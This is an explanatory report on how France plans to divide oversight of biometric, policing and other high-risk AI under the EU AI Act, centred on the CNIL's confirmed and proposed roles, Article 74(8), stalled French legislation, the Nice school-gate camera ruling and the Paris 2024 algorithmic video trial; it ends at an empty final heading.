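# The CNIL's role in overseeing biometric and law-enforcement AI in France under the EU AI Act

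## How the AI Act is enforced, and the French bodies involved

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. It supervises how companies and public bodies, including the police, handle personal data. In September 2025 the French government published a plan for the CNIL to take on a further role under the European Union's AI Act, overseeing many of the AI systems that recognise people by their physical features or that police forces and border guards use.

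The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for others according to their risk, and leaves most enforcement to authorities that each member state must name. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages.

The CNIL has two roles in overseeing AI and may gain a third, so reports that France has "designated" it under the AI Act can mean different things. It enforces data protection law, including when AI systems process personal data. It is also a confirmed fundamental-rights authority under the AI Act, which lets it obtain documents about AI systems. The government's plan would also make it a market surveillance authority, with power to order corrections, withdraw systems and impose penalties.

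### What the Act regulates

The Act's strictest rules are in Article 5, which bans practices such as scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet to build a face-recognition database. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but subject to strict duties, including on data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses.

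Some systems carry only transparency duties. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the examples of AI that interacts directly with people, such as chatbots, and AI that generates deepfakes. All other systems, such as spam filters, have no specific duties, and most AI falls into this group. Authorities can still act against any system that presents a risk.

An organization's duties under the AI Act depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, an annotated copy of the law from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. So a company that sells face-matching software to a police force is the provider, and the force is the deployer. A force that commissions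 its own software and runs it under its own name is both.

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers use to build many different products. National authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, including the bans on certain practices and the duties for high-risk systems.

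*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026 and amended the Act, complicating that division. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group of companies develops both. It is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions for systems that law enforcement and border authorities themselves provide, and for systems used in the administration of justice.

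The police exception depends on who provides the system, which matters for the CNIL. If a company builds a crime-analysis tool on its own general-purpose model and sells it to the French police, then under the wording of the new Article 75, the AI Office would supervise the company and a French authority would supervise the police force as deployer. The exception also ends with a reference to Article 74(6), which concerns financial firms. The drafters presumably meant this to limit only the financial part of the exception, but the sentence can be read another way.

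The French authority could ask the AI Office to assess a suspected infringement by the company, and the Office would have four months to say whether it will act. If an investigation by the Office required access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority would have to assist.

### The national roles

Article 70 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority.

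The market surveillance authority enforces the Act. EU product law has long relied on such bodies to take unsafe goods off the market, and the Act treats AI systems as products for this purpose. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the authority. Under *Article 74* of the Act, providers must give it full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets they used to train, validate and test the system. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to check that the system meets the requirements, and only after it has exhausted the tests it can run on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Each year it must tell the European Commission which prohibited practices occurred and what it did about them.

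A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that test and certify certain high-risk systems, including some biometric systems, before they are sold. It does not inspect AI systems already on the market.

Each state's single point of contact is a market surveillance authority. *Single Point of Contact*, from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes it as the central contact for the AI Office and other states' authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a July 2025 study of national designations, notes that the Act never defines the role's tasks. Article 70 does not give the contact point authority over the other national bodies.

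Article 77 covers fundamental-rights authorities, which are existing bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, that already enforce EU law on fundamental rights. Member states had to publish lists of them by 2 November 2024. The Future of Life Institute, in an overview updated on 17 June 2026, found that all 27 member states had named theirs. Three French bodies are on the Commission's list. These authorities can obtain documentation they need for their own mandates and ask a market surveillance authority to test a system. Article 77 does not let them fine anyone or pull a system from the market.

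Under the 2026 amendment, requests for documents now go to the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay and, where necessary, get them from the provider or deployer. If a state has not yet named that authority, it is unclear who would answer the request. The amendment does not change the bodies' other powers, so the CNIL can still demand information directly under data protection law.

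Article 70 requires all national competent authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but governments have not taken this to exclude ministries. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority, and Ireland made a minister its single point of contact. The Act sets a much stricter test for policing, borders and justice.

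### Article 74(8): who may oversee AI in policing

Article 74(8) applies only to certain high-risk systems in Annex III. It covers the biometric systems in point 1 (remote biometric identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition) when they are used for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy. It also covers all systems in points 6, 7 and 8, which deal with law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. "Law enforcement" in the Act includes work that others do on behalf of the police, so a system is still covered if a contractor uses it for that work.

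For all of these systems, the state can name either its data protection authority or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU law on personal data in policing and criminal justice. The data protection authority is the body responsible under that directive or under the GDPR (the EU's general data protection regulation).

Those conditions require the authority to act with complete independence and take instructions from no one. It needs its own staff and a separate public budget. Its members must be appointed through a transparent procedure and serve for at least four years, and the state can remove them early only on narrow grounds such as serious misconduct. Article 74(8) also bars market surveillance from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

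France therefore could not give this work to a ministry. The CNIL was the obvious candidate, since it is the French authority under both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. The alternatives were to create a similar body or to use another independent one, such as the Defender of Rights (France's ombudsman), if its statute met every condition.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in the legal commentary *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, report that the Commission's first draft let states choose other authorities that supervise law enforcement or border management. Parliament and the Council both removed that option. The commentary describes naming data protection authorities as mandatory in the areas that Article 74(8) covers. This slightly overstates the rule, because the text still lets states name an equally independent authority instead.

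Article 74(8) does not cover high-risk biometric systems used outside police, border or court work, such as a shop's AI for reading its customers' emotions. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it also does not settle who enforces the bans in Article 5, even when the suspected offender is a police force. France was free to decide who would oversee both areas and who would coordinate the whole arrangement.

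Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou have two doubts about giving this work to data protection authorities. The first is about resources, since these authorities already struggle to keep up with data protection cases and have done little so far to enforce the Law Enforcement Directive. The second is that an authority acting "only" as a market surveillance authority might lack the independence that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires for data protection supervision. The first doubt seems more serious, because Article 74(8) already requires an independent body. But the second has some merit in France, where the plan puts a ministry directorate in charge of coordination.

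### Penalties and dates

Article 99 caps fines for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The cap is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. The 2026 amendment extended the lower figure to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, except for prohibited practices.

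These maximum fines are less of a threat to a police force than to a company, because each member state decides whether and to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies. Where national law does not allow such fines, the authorities have to rely on orders, warnings and publicity.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for naming market surveillance and notifying authorities |
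| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including Article 74 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including biometrics, policing, borders and justice |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

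The Annex III duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards and partly to the states' slowness in setting up supervision. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* counted France among 13 states that had announced no authorities a week before the 2025 deadline, reportedly because of difficulty in dividing powers between the bodies concerned. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had named both kinds of authority. France was in a middle group of 12 with proposals, announcements or only one authority in place. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that missed the deadline.

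The AI Act's bans already bind the French police, but its high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and systems already in service by then have longer to comply. If the police start using a face-matching system in 2026 and nobody significantly changes its design, it need not meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030, though data protection law applies throughout.

### The CNIL, the DGCCRF and the DGE

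Parliament created the CNIL in January 1978, after a public outcry over a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. Its purpose has included monitoring the state from the start. The CNIL is an independent administrative authority, which in French law means a public body that no minister can instruct.

A college of 18 members runs the CNIL. Four are members of parliament, two come from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, six come from the country's highest courts, and one heads the commission on access to administrative documents. The other five are qualified outsiders, three of whom the government appoints. Marie-Laure Denis, a member of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), has chaired the CNIL since February 2019. The chair orders inspections and can refer a case for punishment, but does not sit on the *formation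 restreinte*, the six-member panel that decides on the sanction.

The other two bodies in the plan belong to the economy ministry. The DGCCRF, the directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, inspects shops, websites and products, so it is already familiar with market surveillance. The DGE, the directorate for enterprises, designs policy to help French businesses grow, including those that develop AI. Both heads answer to the minister, so neither directorate is independent of government.

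The economy minister's authority over the DGCCRF and the DGE matters mainly because the Act also covers the police and the gendarmerie. They answer to the interior minister, who sits in the same cabinet. If a ministry directorate found that a police system broke the Act, the two ministers or the prime minister could settle the matter before any order was issued. The customs directorate, whose officers also work at the border, belongs to the same group of economic and finance ministries as the DGCCRF and the DGE. No minister can tell the CNIL to drop a case, but its funding comes from the state budget, which the government drafts and parliament votes on.

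## How France plans to divide oversight, and whether the plan is law

The DGE published the government's plan on 9 September 2025, five weeks after the EU deadline for naming authorities. The plan would give the CNIL a larger role than Article 74(8) requires. The CNIL would oversee biometric AI used by anyone, including shops and employers, and would enforce most of the Act's bans. The plan cannot take effect until Parliament approves it, and Parliament had not done so by May 2026.

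### Who would oversee what

*EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis from early 2026, counts 17 market surveillance authorities in the plan. The CNIL would oversee 15 uses of AI, the DGCCRF 14, and the media regulator Arcom seven. Most of the others already check a type of product, such as lifts or medical devices, and would have one to three uses each.

Each "use" is one line in the government's chart, whether it covers all of law enforcement or just toy safety, so the figures are a poor measure of workload.

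| Area | Authority under the plan |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in biometrics, law enforcement, border control and employment | CNIL |
| Bans on predicting that a person will commit a crime, scraping images for face databases, inferring emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as race from biometric data, and live biometric identification for law enforcement | CNIL |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | CNIL |
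| Ban on social scoring | CNIL and DGCCRF |
| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |
| Education and training | CNIL for education, DGCCRF for vocational training |
| Essential private and public services | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor, for financial firms' financial services; CNIL for the rest |
| Administration of justice | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes for systems that judicial authorities put into service or use; CNIL for the rest |
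| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Transparency of chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | DGCCRF and Arcom, or Arcom alone for text on matters of public interest |
| Critical infrastructure | Security officials in the economy and ecology ministries |
| Regulated products | Mostly the bodies that already check those products |

Under the French plan, the CNIL would oversee 15 uses of AI, ten of them alone. It would share oversight of social scoring and democratic processes with another body. In education, essential services and justice, the CNIL and another body would each oversee separate parts.

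Having the three high courts oversee the courts' own AI systems fits the Act's rule that market surveillance must not interfere with judges. But Article 74(8) covers justice and democratic processes as well as policing, so the high courts and Arcom would have to meet the same independence conditions as the CNIL.

The plan also covers only the eight original bans. It assigns no one to oversee the later, December 2026 bans on AI that generates abusive sexual images.

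### Coordination and shared expertise

The DGE's "strategic" coordination mostly means representing France. It would hold the French seat on the AI Board, the committee of member states that advises on how to apply the Act. It would also house the single liaison office, which, under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, presents the agreed position of a country's authorities to the rest of the EU.

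The DGCCRF's "operational" coordination is closer to daily casework. The agency would be the single point of contact, which the European Commission describes as serving both the public and other authorities. It would also represent the French market surveillance authorities in the AI Board's standing subgroup, where national authorities discuss enforcement.

Neither role would let a directorate give the CNIL orders, but the arrangement could affect which French views reach the other member states. If the AI Board discussed live face recognition, France's representative would come from the DGE, whose job is to help businesses grow. The CNIL would have to rely on the DGE to pass on its opinion, unless the Board invited the CNIL separately.

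Engineers from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, the government's centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, would help all the authorities check whether systems comply. *EU AI Act Implementation* presents sharing these engineers as an answer to tight budgets and a possible shortage of specialists, since 17 bodies would otherwise have to recruit their own. The CNIL's innovation laboratory has already worked with PEReN on deepfakes.

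The pool seems sensible for toys or chatbots, but it is more awkward for policing because ANSSI and PEReN both belong to the executive. If the CNIL asked them to test an interior ministry system, government engineers would be examining a government tool. The CNIL could avoid this only if it had enough engineers of its own.

### Three examples

Suppose a police force buys software that compares faces in camera footage with a database of suspects. If the force uses it live in a public place, the Article 5 ban and its exceptions apply. If officers use it later on recordings, it is a high-risk biometric system. A vendor that built the database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet has broken a separate ban.

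The CNIL alone would be responsible for both the police force and the vendor in all of these situations, except that the EU's AI Office would supervise a vendor that built the software on its own general-purpose model. Someone who complained to the DGCCRF, the public contact point, would depend on it to pass the complaint to the CNIL.

The ACPR would oversee a bank's use of AI to decide who gets a loan. This follows the Act, which by default leaves such systems to the authority that already supervises the bank. But the ACPR would cover only financial services, so the same bank's software for ranking job applicants would fall to the CNIL, and its customer chatbot to the DGCCRF and Arcom.

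The CNIL would also keep its data protection powers over the loan decisions. A rejected applicant could complain to the ACPR that the scoring system breaks the AI Act, and to the CNIL that the bank misused personal data.

A rental platform that scores people on their social media posts and turns away those with low scores could fall under the Act's ban on social scoring. The ban applies when scoring people on their behaviour or personality leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Both the DGCCRF and the CNIL could take the case, and the government's chart does not specify which would lead. The DGCCRF might treat it as a consumer protection problem, and the CNIL as a misuse of personal data.

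If a benefits office did the scoring, the CNIL would be the more natural lead, because the DGCCRF mainly deals with businesses. Either way, the two bodies would need to agree on who investigates and who imposes the penalty. Otherwise, both could open a case, or each could wait for the other.

### Is the plan too fragmented?

Guillaume Kasbarian, a centrist deputy, raised this objection with the CNIL's chair, Marie-Laure Denis, at a hearing in December 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025) records him asking who would do what among some twenty bodies. He may have been adding the DGE, ANSSI and PEReN to the 17 authorities. Denis replied that having many regulators is normal when the law regulates products. She said that medicines and toys each have their own regulator, and that AI would follow the same logic, with other bodies coordinating the regulators.

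*EU AI Act Implementation* calls the framework complex because so many authorities would share responsibilities. The DGCCRF and Arcom would almost always have to work with at least one other body. But it adds that the plan creates no new authorities, so most firms would deal with regulators they already know. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the design pragmatic and sees the main difficulty as keeping practice consistent across specialist regulators.

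The "usual regulators" argument works for a toy maker, which the DGCCRF inspects anyway, but less well for the bank described above. The bank would deal with four authorities over three pieces of software, and one of them would be a media regulator that has little to do with banks today. A recital in the EU's 2026 amendment has since called on the Commission and national authorities to prevent overlaps in supervision (Council of the European Union, 2026).

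Denis has conceded part of the objection too. In the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), she writes that the CNIL used to have "a sort of monopoly" in its field. She adds that working with other regulators requires robust procedures that often do not exist yet. It also increases the CNIL's workload.

The objection has little force for biometrics, policing and borders, though, because the CNIL would be the only French authority overseeing these areas. A police force would deal with it on both data protection and the AI Act.

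### How the legislation stalled

Parliament had an early chance to settle the CNIL's role but put off the decision. The Senate had added provisions on the CNIL and AI to Article 23 of a bill. In March 2025 the deputies Jean Terlier and Éric Bothorel proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to remove them, and it passed. They called the Senate's changes premature because the AI Act already defined part of the CNIL's role and a law would have to set out each authority's powers by 2 August 2025. No such law had been passed by that date.

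The government next turned to the DDADUE bill of November 2025, which has some 70 articles adapting French law to EU rules on subjects including gas networks and fishing. *EU AI Act Implementation*, citing the news service Contexte, reports that the bill at first included provisions naming the AI authorities. The version that went to Parliament did not include those provisions.

In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques*, a Senate committee report on the bill, Duplomb, Gremillet and Housseau (2026) write that the DGE told the committee the government had intended to set out the division of powers in Article 24. The senators link the omission to difficulties raised by the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills before they reach Parliament and would also be one of the overseers under the plan.

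The version of Article 24 that the committee received inserts a single new article into France's 2004 law on the digital economy. The new article makes AI systems subject to the AI Act and adopts the Act's definitions. This changes almost nothing, because an EU regulation already applies directly. The new article's main use is to provide a place in French law where later provisions can be added.

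The committee approved Article 24 unchanged on 4 February 2026, but asked the government to table an amendment on the authorities in time for the full debate. The Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill, reports that the committee called it essential for senators to debate how Arcom, the CNIL, the DGE and the DGCCRF would divide the work. The Senate passed the bill at first reading on 18 February, in the text published as the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026). The bill still had to go through the National Assembly.

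### Has France designated the CNIL?

France has designated the CNIL as a fundamental-rights authority under Article 77. The CNIL says the designation was made in 2025 and expects further powers in 2026. When the CNIL published its annual report in May 2026, France had not designated it as a market surveillance authority.

Some of the confusion comes from the annual report. In her foreword, Denis lists four AI roles that the executive has given the CNIL "subject to confirmation by Parliament": data protection, checking for prohibited uses, fundamental rights and market surveillance. Only the two enforcement roles under the AI Act, checking for prohibited uses and market surveillance, depend on Parliament. The CNIL has had data protection powers for decades, and its fundamental-rights role is already official.

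Elsewhere in the same report, the CNIL's secretary-general and his deputy say that Parliament is examining the national scheme. This is compatible with what Denis wrote, since the DDADUE bill was before Parliament and the government had promised to add the scheme to it. But even with that amendment, the bill would not designate any authority until it became law.

Other accounts present the CNIL's roles as more settled than the CNIL does. Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, a summary of the annual report, describes the CNIL as "already designated" to monitor prohibited uses and "expected" to become a market surveillance authority. This distinction is mistaken, because enforcing the bans is part of a market surveillance authority's job. Denis herself used the future tense for the monitoring of prohibited uses. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms'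 work, calls a single point of contact "designated" but adds that Parliament must still approve the division of responsibilities.

Article 35 of the DDADUE bill designates the CNIL and Arcom for the EU regulation on political advertising, as the Sénat explains in another committee report. A reader searching the bill for the CNIL could easily mistake this for the AI Act designation.

In April 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact had no entry for France, nor the asterisk that marked Spain's and Luxembourg's choices as awaiting final adoption. The list can lag behind national decisions, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the CNIL's account and the Future of Life Institute's June overview.

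The CNIL's market surveillance role is therefore most likely still only planned in December 2026. The evidence for this dates from before the summer, and Parliament could have passed a law since. If it has, the text will be in the Journal officiel, the state's official gazette, and the CNIL's powers will depend on it rather than on the 2025 chart.

### What France can enforce without the law

The AI Act's bans have bound companies and public bodies in France since February 2025 and need no French law to take effect. Until Parliament names an authority to enforce them, however, no French body can use the Act to fine a company or order it to withdraw a system. The delay matters less for high-risk systems in biometrics and policing, because the Act's requirements for them do not start until December 2027.

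Duplomb and colleagues write that France must legislate to name its authorities, so a government announcement is not enough. Penalties also raise a constitutional issue. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, a review of developments in 2025, covers a Constitutional Council decision of 8 August 2025 that applied the right to remain silent to the CNIL's penalty procedure. The Council repeated that when an independent authority has the power to punish, statute must provide safeguards for people's constitutional rights. A law naming the CNIL would therefore probably also have to create a procedure for AI Act fines or extend the one the CNIL already uses.

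In the meantime, the CNIL can use data protection law. For example, the AI Act bans employers from using AI to read their staff's emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The CNIL could order an employer doing this to stop and could fine it under the GDPR. Denis told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that these fines are limited to €20 million or, for companies, up to 4% of worldwide turnover (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €40 million, compared with €70 million under the AI Act.

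The GDPR largely doesn't apply to the company that sold the software if it never handles the employees' data, whereas the AI Act also bans selling such a system for use at work. The GDPR doesn't apply to a manipulative system that uses no personal data either.

The CNIL can also act against the police under data protection law. Denis told deputies in December 2025 that the CNIL's sanctions panel had reprimanded the interior and justice ministries a year earlier over the TAJ, the national file on people involved in criminal investigations. The panel ordered them to bring the file up to date, and Denis said the CNIL would check again once the deadline had passed.

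The fundamental-rights role adds little to these powers for now, because the CNIL has to request documents through a market surveillance authority, which France has not named. Under the plan, the CNIL would often be that authority, including for police systems, but it would have to ask the ACPR for documents about a bank's credit scoring.

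## What the CNIL would oversee in biometrics and policing

The government's plan would make the CNIL responsible for broad areas such as "biometrics" and "law enforcement", but the AI Act treats the systems within each area very differently. Police can search a database for the face of a robber filmed by a shop's camera, but they can scan the faces of passers-by live only in a few serious situations, and only where national law permits it. Much of the camera software that French towns want, such as tools that spot badly parked cars, is not biometric, and the Act barely regulates it, although data protection law does.

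### Which uses the Act bans

Biometric identification means working out who someone is by comparing their face, voice, gait or another bodily feature with a database. It is "remote" when the person takes no active part, typically because the camera is at a distance. An airport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo only verifies a claimed identity, so it is not remote identification.

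| Use | Banned | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time remote identification | Law enforcement use in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions | Use under the exceptions, and any other real-time use |
| Post-remote identification | No general ban, but police cannot use it in an untargeted way | Yes |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Inferring other sensitive or protected traits |
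| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use elsewhere |
| Predicting that a person will offend | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits | Risk assessments that also rely on other evidence |
| Face databases | Building or expanding them by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | The systems that search them |

The three exceptions for live identification cover the search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; the prevention of a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and the search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the comparison, though the Act does not give a cut-off in minutes.

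The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A supermarket that compared customers' faces with a list of shoplifters would be using a high-risk system, not a prohibited one. The GDPR would be a bigger obstacle, because it prohibits identifying people by their biometric data unless a narrow exception applies.

Emotion recognition covers intentions as well as emotions, but only when the system infers them from biometric data, so software that detects anger in the wording of emails doesn't qualify. The definition probably includes software that claims to tell from people's movements that they are about to attack someone, so it could cover some behaviour-detecting cameras.

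The ban on crime prediction covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police cannot use a tool that scores a resident's risk of committing burglary only from their age, debts and neighbourhood, but they can use one that helps an officer assess a suspect already linked to a burglary by verifiable facts. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen generally fall outside the ban because they are about places.

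### One police system from purchase to correction

Suppose that Parliament has made the CNIL the market surveillance authority and that in 2028, once the high-risk duties apply, the interior ministry buys software that compares faces in recorded footage with photographs of known offenders. French police already run searches like this on the TAJ.

The vendor must have the system assessed before selling it. Under Article 43, a vendor that fully applies the EU's technical standards can do the assessment itself. If the standards don't exist or the vendor has not fully applied them, an outside body must examine the vendor's quality management and technical documentation. For most biometric systems the vendor can choose a commercial certifier, but for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the authority responsible under Article 74(8) does the examination instead.

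The CNIL could therefore approve a system and later have to investigate it. In the CNIL's annual report, Marie-Laure Denis expects its new work to include certifying compliance in some cases. The CNIL may be slow to find fault with a product it has approved, and the Act does not require separate teams for approval and investigation. Other policing tools, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, do not create this conflict because their vendors always assess them internally.

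The vendor then registers the system in an EU database, and the ministry registers its use. Article 49 puts policing and border systems in a non-public section that only the Commission and the Article 74(8) authorities can open. Entries there leave out the usual description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of the user's assessment of its impact on fundamental rights. Journalists could not use the database to find out which face-recognition systems the police have, so the public would depend on the CNIL to check them.

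Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation under Article 26, either beforehand or within 48 hours. It must come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

Police need no authorisation to use biometric identification software for the initial identification of a potential suspect, if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption is large because identifying an unknown robber on CCTV is one of the main reasons for buying such software.

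Officers cannot take a decision that harms someone based on a match alone. Normally two competent people must confirm each match separately, though national law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. The force must record each search in the case file, which the CNIL can ask to see, and send the CNIL an annual report. It can withhold sensitive operational data in both cases.

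If the police switched the software to live cameras, Article 5 would impose stricter conditions. They could use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they were looking for. They would need an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights and, for each use, prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. They would also have to notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. The CNIL would fill both roles in France, and it would report to the Commission every year. Being notified would not give the CNIL a veto, but it would have one if French law also made it the authorising body.

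Article 78 restricts the CNIL's inspection powers under Article 74 when the police have developed the system themselves. The technical documentation stays on police premises. The CNIL can consult it immediately or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance can read it.

If the CNIL found that the software often misidentified women, for example, it could order the vendor to correct the software or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days. If the vendor did nothing, the CNIL could prohibit or restrict the software. The new role would mainly add this power over vendors to the CNIL's existing data protection powers.

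### Limits on the CNIL's powers over the police

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, whichever body uses it. The DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, also conducts criminal investigations. A tool it uses only for intelligence is exempt, but the same tool would come under the Act once investigators used it to build a criminal case. The CNIL might struggle to tell from outside how a tool is being used. But it has some access under data protection law, and reports that it has checked intelligence files at individuals' request since 1978.

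Advance checks are also weaker in urgent cases. Police can start live identification without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours, and can register the use afterwards. In an exceptional public-security emergency, they can put a high-risk system into service before anyone has assessed it, and ask the market surveillance authority for permission during or after use. If the request is refused, they must stop and discard the results, but they may already have acted on them.

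French data protection law does not let the CNIL fine the state for its own data processing, so the TAJ case ended without a fine. If Parliament adopts the same rule for the AI Act, the CNIL could fine the vendor in the example above, and perhaps a town that misused the software, but not the interior ministry.

A state that wants to use the exceptions for live identification must pass a law setting out who can request authorisation, for which purposes and under whose supervision, and must notify the Commission within 30 days. Without such a law, the ban applies in full. National law can be stricter than the Act.

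### The Nice school-gate cameras

The CNIL's clearest recent victory over camera software did not depend on the AI Act. Nice wanted to run an algorithm on its street cameras to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alert the municipal police. The CNIL inspected the city in April 2023 and later required it to submit an impact assessment and request an opinion. In its May 2025 opinion, the CNIL concluded that French law did not permit the system. The Conseil d'État rejected Nice's challenge to this conclusion on 30 January 2026, in a decision published in English as *Municipality of Nice* (2026).

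France's internal security code lets public authorities film streets for listed purposes, including detecting traffic offences and protecting public buildings. It also makes street cameras subject to the GDPR and France's data protection act. The judges rejected the city of Nice's argument that permission to film was enough, because the code did not expressly allow "systematic and automated analysis" of the images and no other provision authorised it.

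Nice also argued that its system was not high-risk under the AI Act. The city was probably right, since the software detected cars, not faces or bodies. The Conseil d'État did not need to decide this, because the city would have lost either way. A system that meets the AI Act's conditions, or falls outside them, still needs a legal basis in French law to process personal data.

The reasoning about parked cars also applies to other automated analysis of street-camera footage that lacks express permission. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), a deputy said that some towns had already acquired such tools, although the law allowed them only for events like the Olympics.

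### The Paris 2024 video trial

For the Olympics, Parliament had given the express permission that Nice lacked. Article 10 of a May 2023 law set up a temporary trial of algorithmic video surveillance. According to a press release from the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's Constitutional Council, software could analyse images from fixed cameras and aircraft, including drones, to detect and report certain events. It could be used only to prevent terrorism or serious threats to people's safety at sports, recreational or cultural events.

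Denis described the law's main safeguards to deputies at an Assemblée nationale hearing in December 2025. The law excluded facial recognition, sound recording and automated decisions, and required an evaluation, which an independent committee carried out. The CNIL chose two of the committee's members.

| Use in the trial | Result, according to Denis |
|---|---|
| Detecting weapons | False-positive rates of 50–70% |
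| Detecting a person who has fallen | False-positive rates of 50–70% |
| Detecting entry into a forbidden zone | More reliable |
| Detecting vehicles going the wrong way | More reliable |

Denis presumably meant that 50–70% of the alerts were wrong. At that rate, an operator would dismiss one or two false weapon alerts for every real one. Denis also said the heavy police presence at the Games may have made the software less useful than it would be elsewhere. Julien Rancoule, a far-right deputy, summarised the committee's verdict as mixed, with uneven performance but no breach of constitutional, European or legal requirements.

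People had little chance, however, to challenge the trial. In an example from the Defender of Rights, cited in an Assemblée nationale document, the Paris police authority signed an order on 25 July 2024 allowing the software from the next day. It did not publish the order until 30 July, too late for anyone to go to court before the cameras started.

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. In *Amendement no 211 (Rect)* to a transport security bill, the conservative deputy Éric Pauget proposed extending it to the end of 2027. Deputies adopted the amendment, but the Constitutional Council struck the extension from the final law in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the rest of the bill.

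The government tried again to extend the trial to 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the Alps. In December 2025, the bill's rapporteur told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the 2024 trial had been too rushed to show what the technology could do. Parliament adopted the bill's definitive text, published by the Sénat, in February 2026. The extension evidently became law, since a government amendment from July 2026 refers to 2027 as the date already in force.

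That amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026), went much further. It extended the trial to 31 December 2030 and opened it to political events such as summits, and to places at lasting risk, such as tourist sites, on a list drawn up by the interior minister. Permission to use the software at those places would last as long as permission for the cameras, while permission for events would still last one month at a time.

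Deputies adopted the amendment as part of RIPOST, a public-order bill. Parliament passed the bill in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), an assessment by the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, lists algorithmic video among the main measures adopted. The trial therefore very probably runs until the end of 2030. The government says it needs more varied settings to evaluate the technology, which is reasonable after the short 2024 trial. But using the software at a tourist site all year for several years is hard to distinguish from deploying it permanently.

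### Age-estimating cameras in tobacconists

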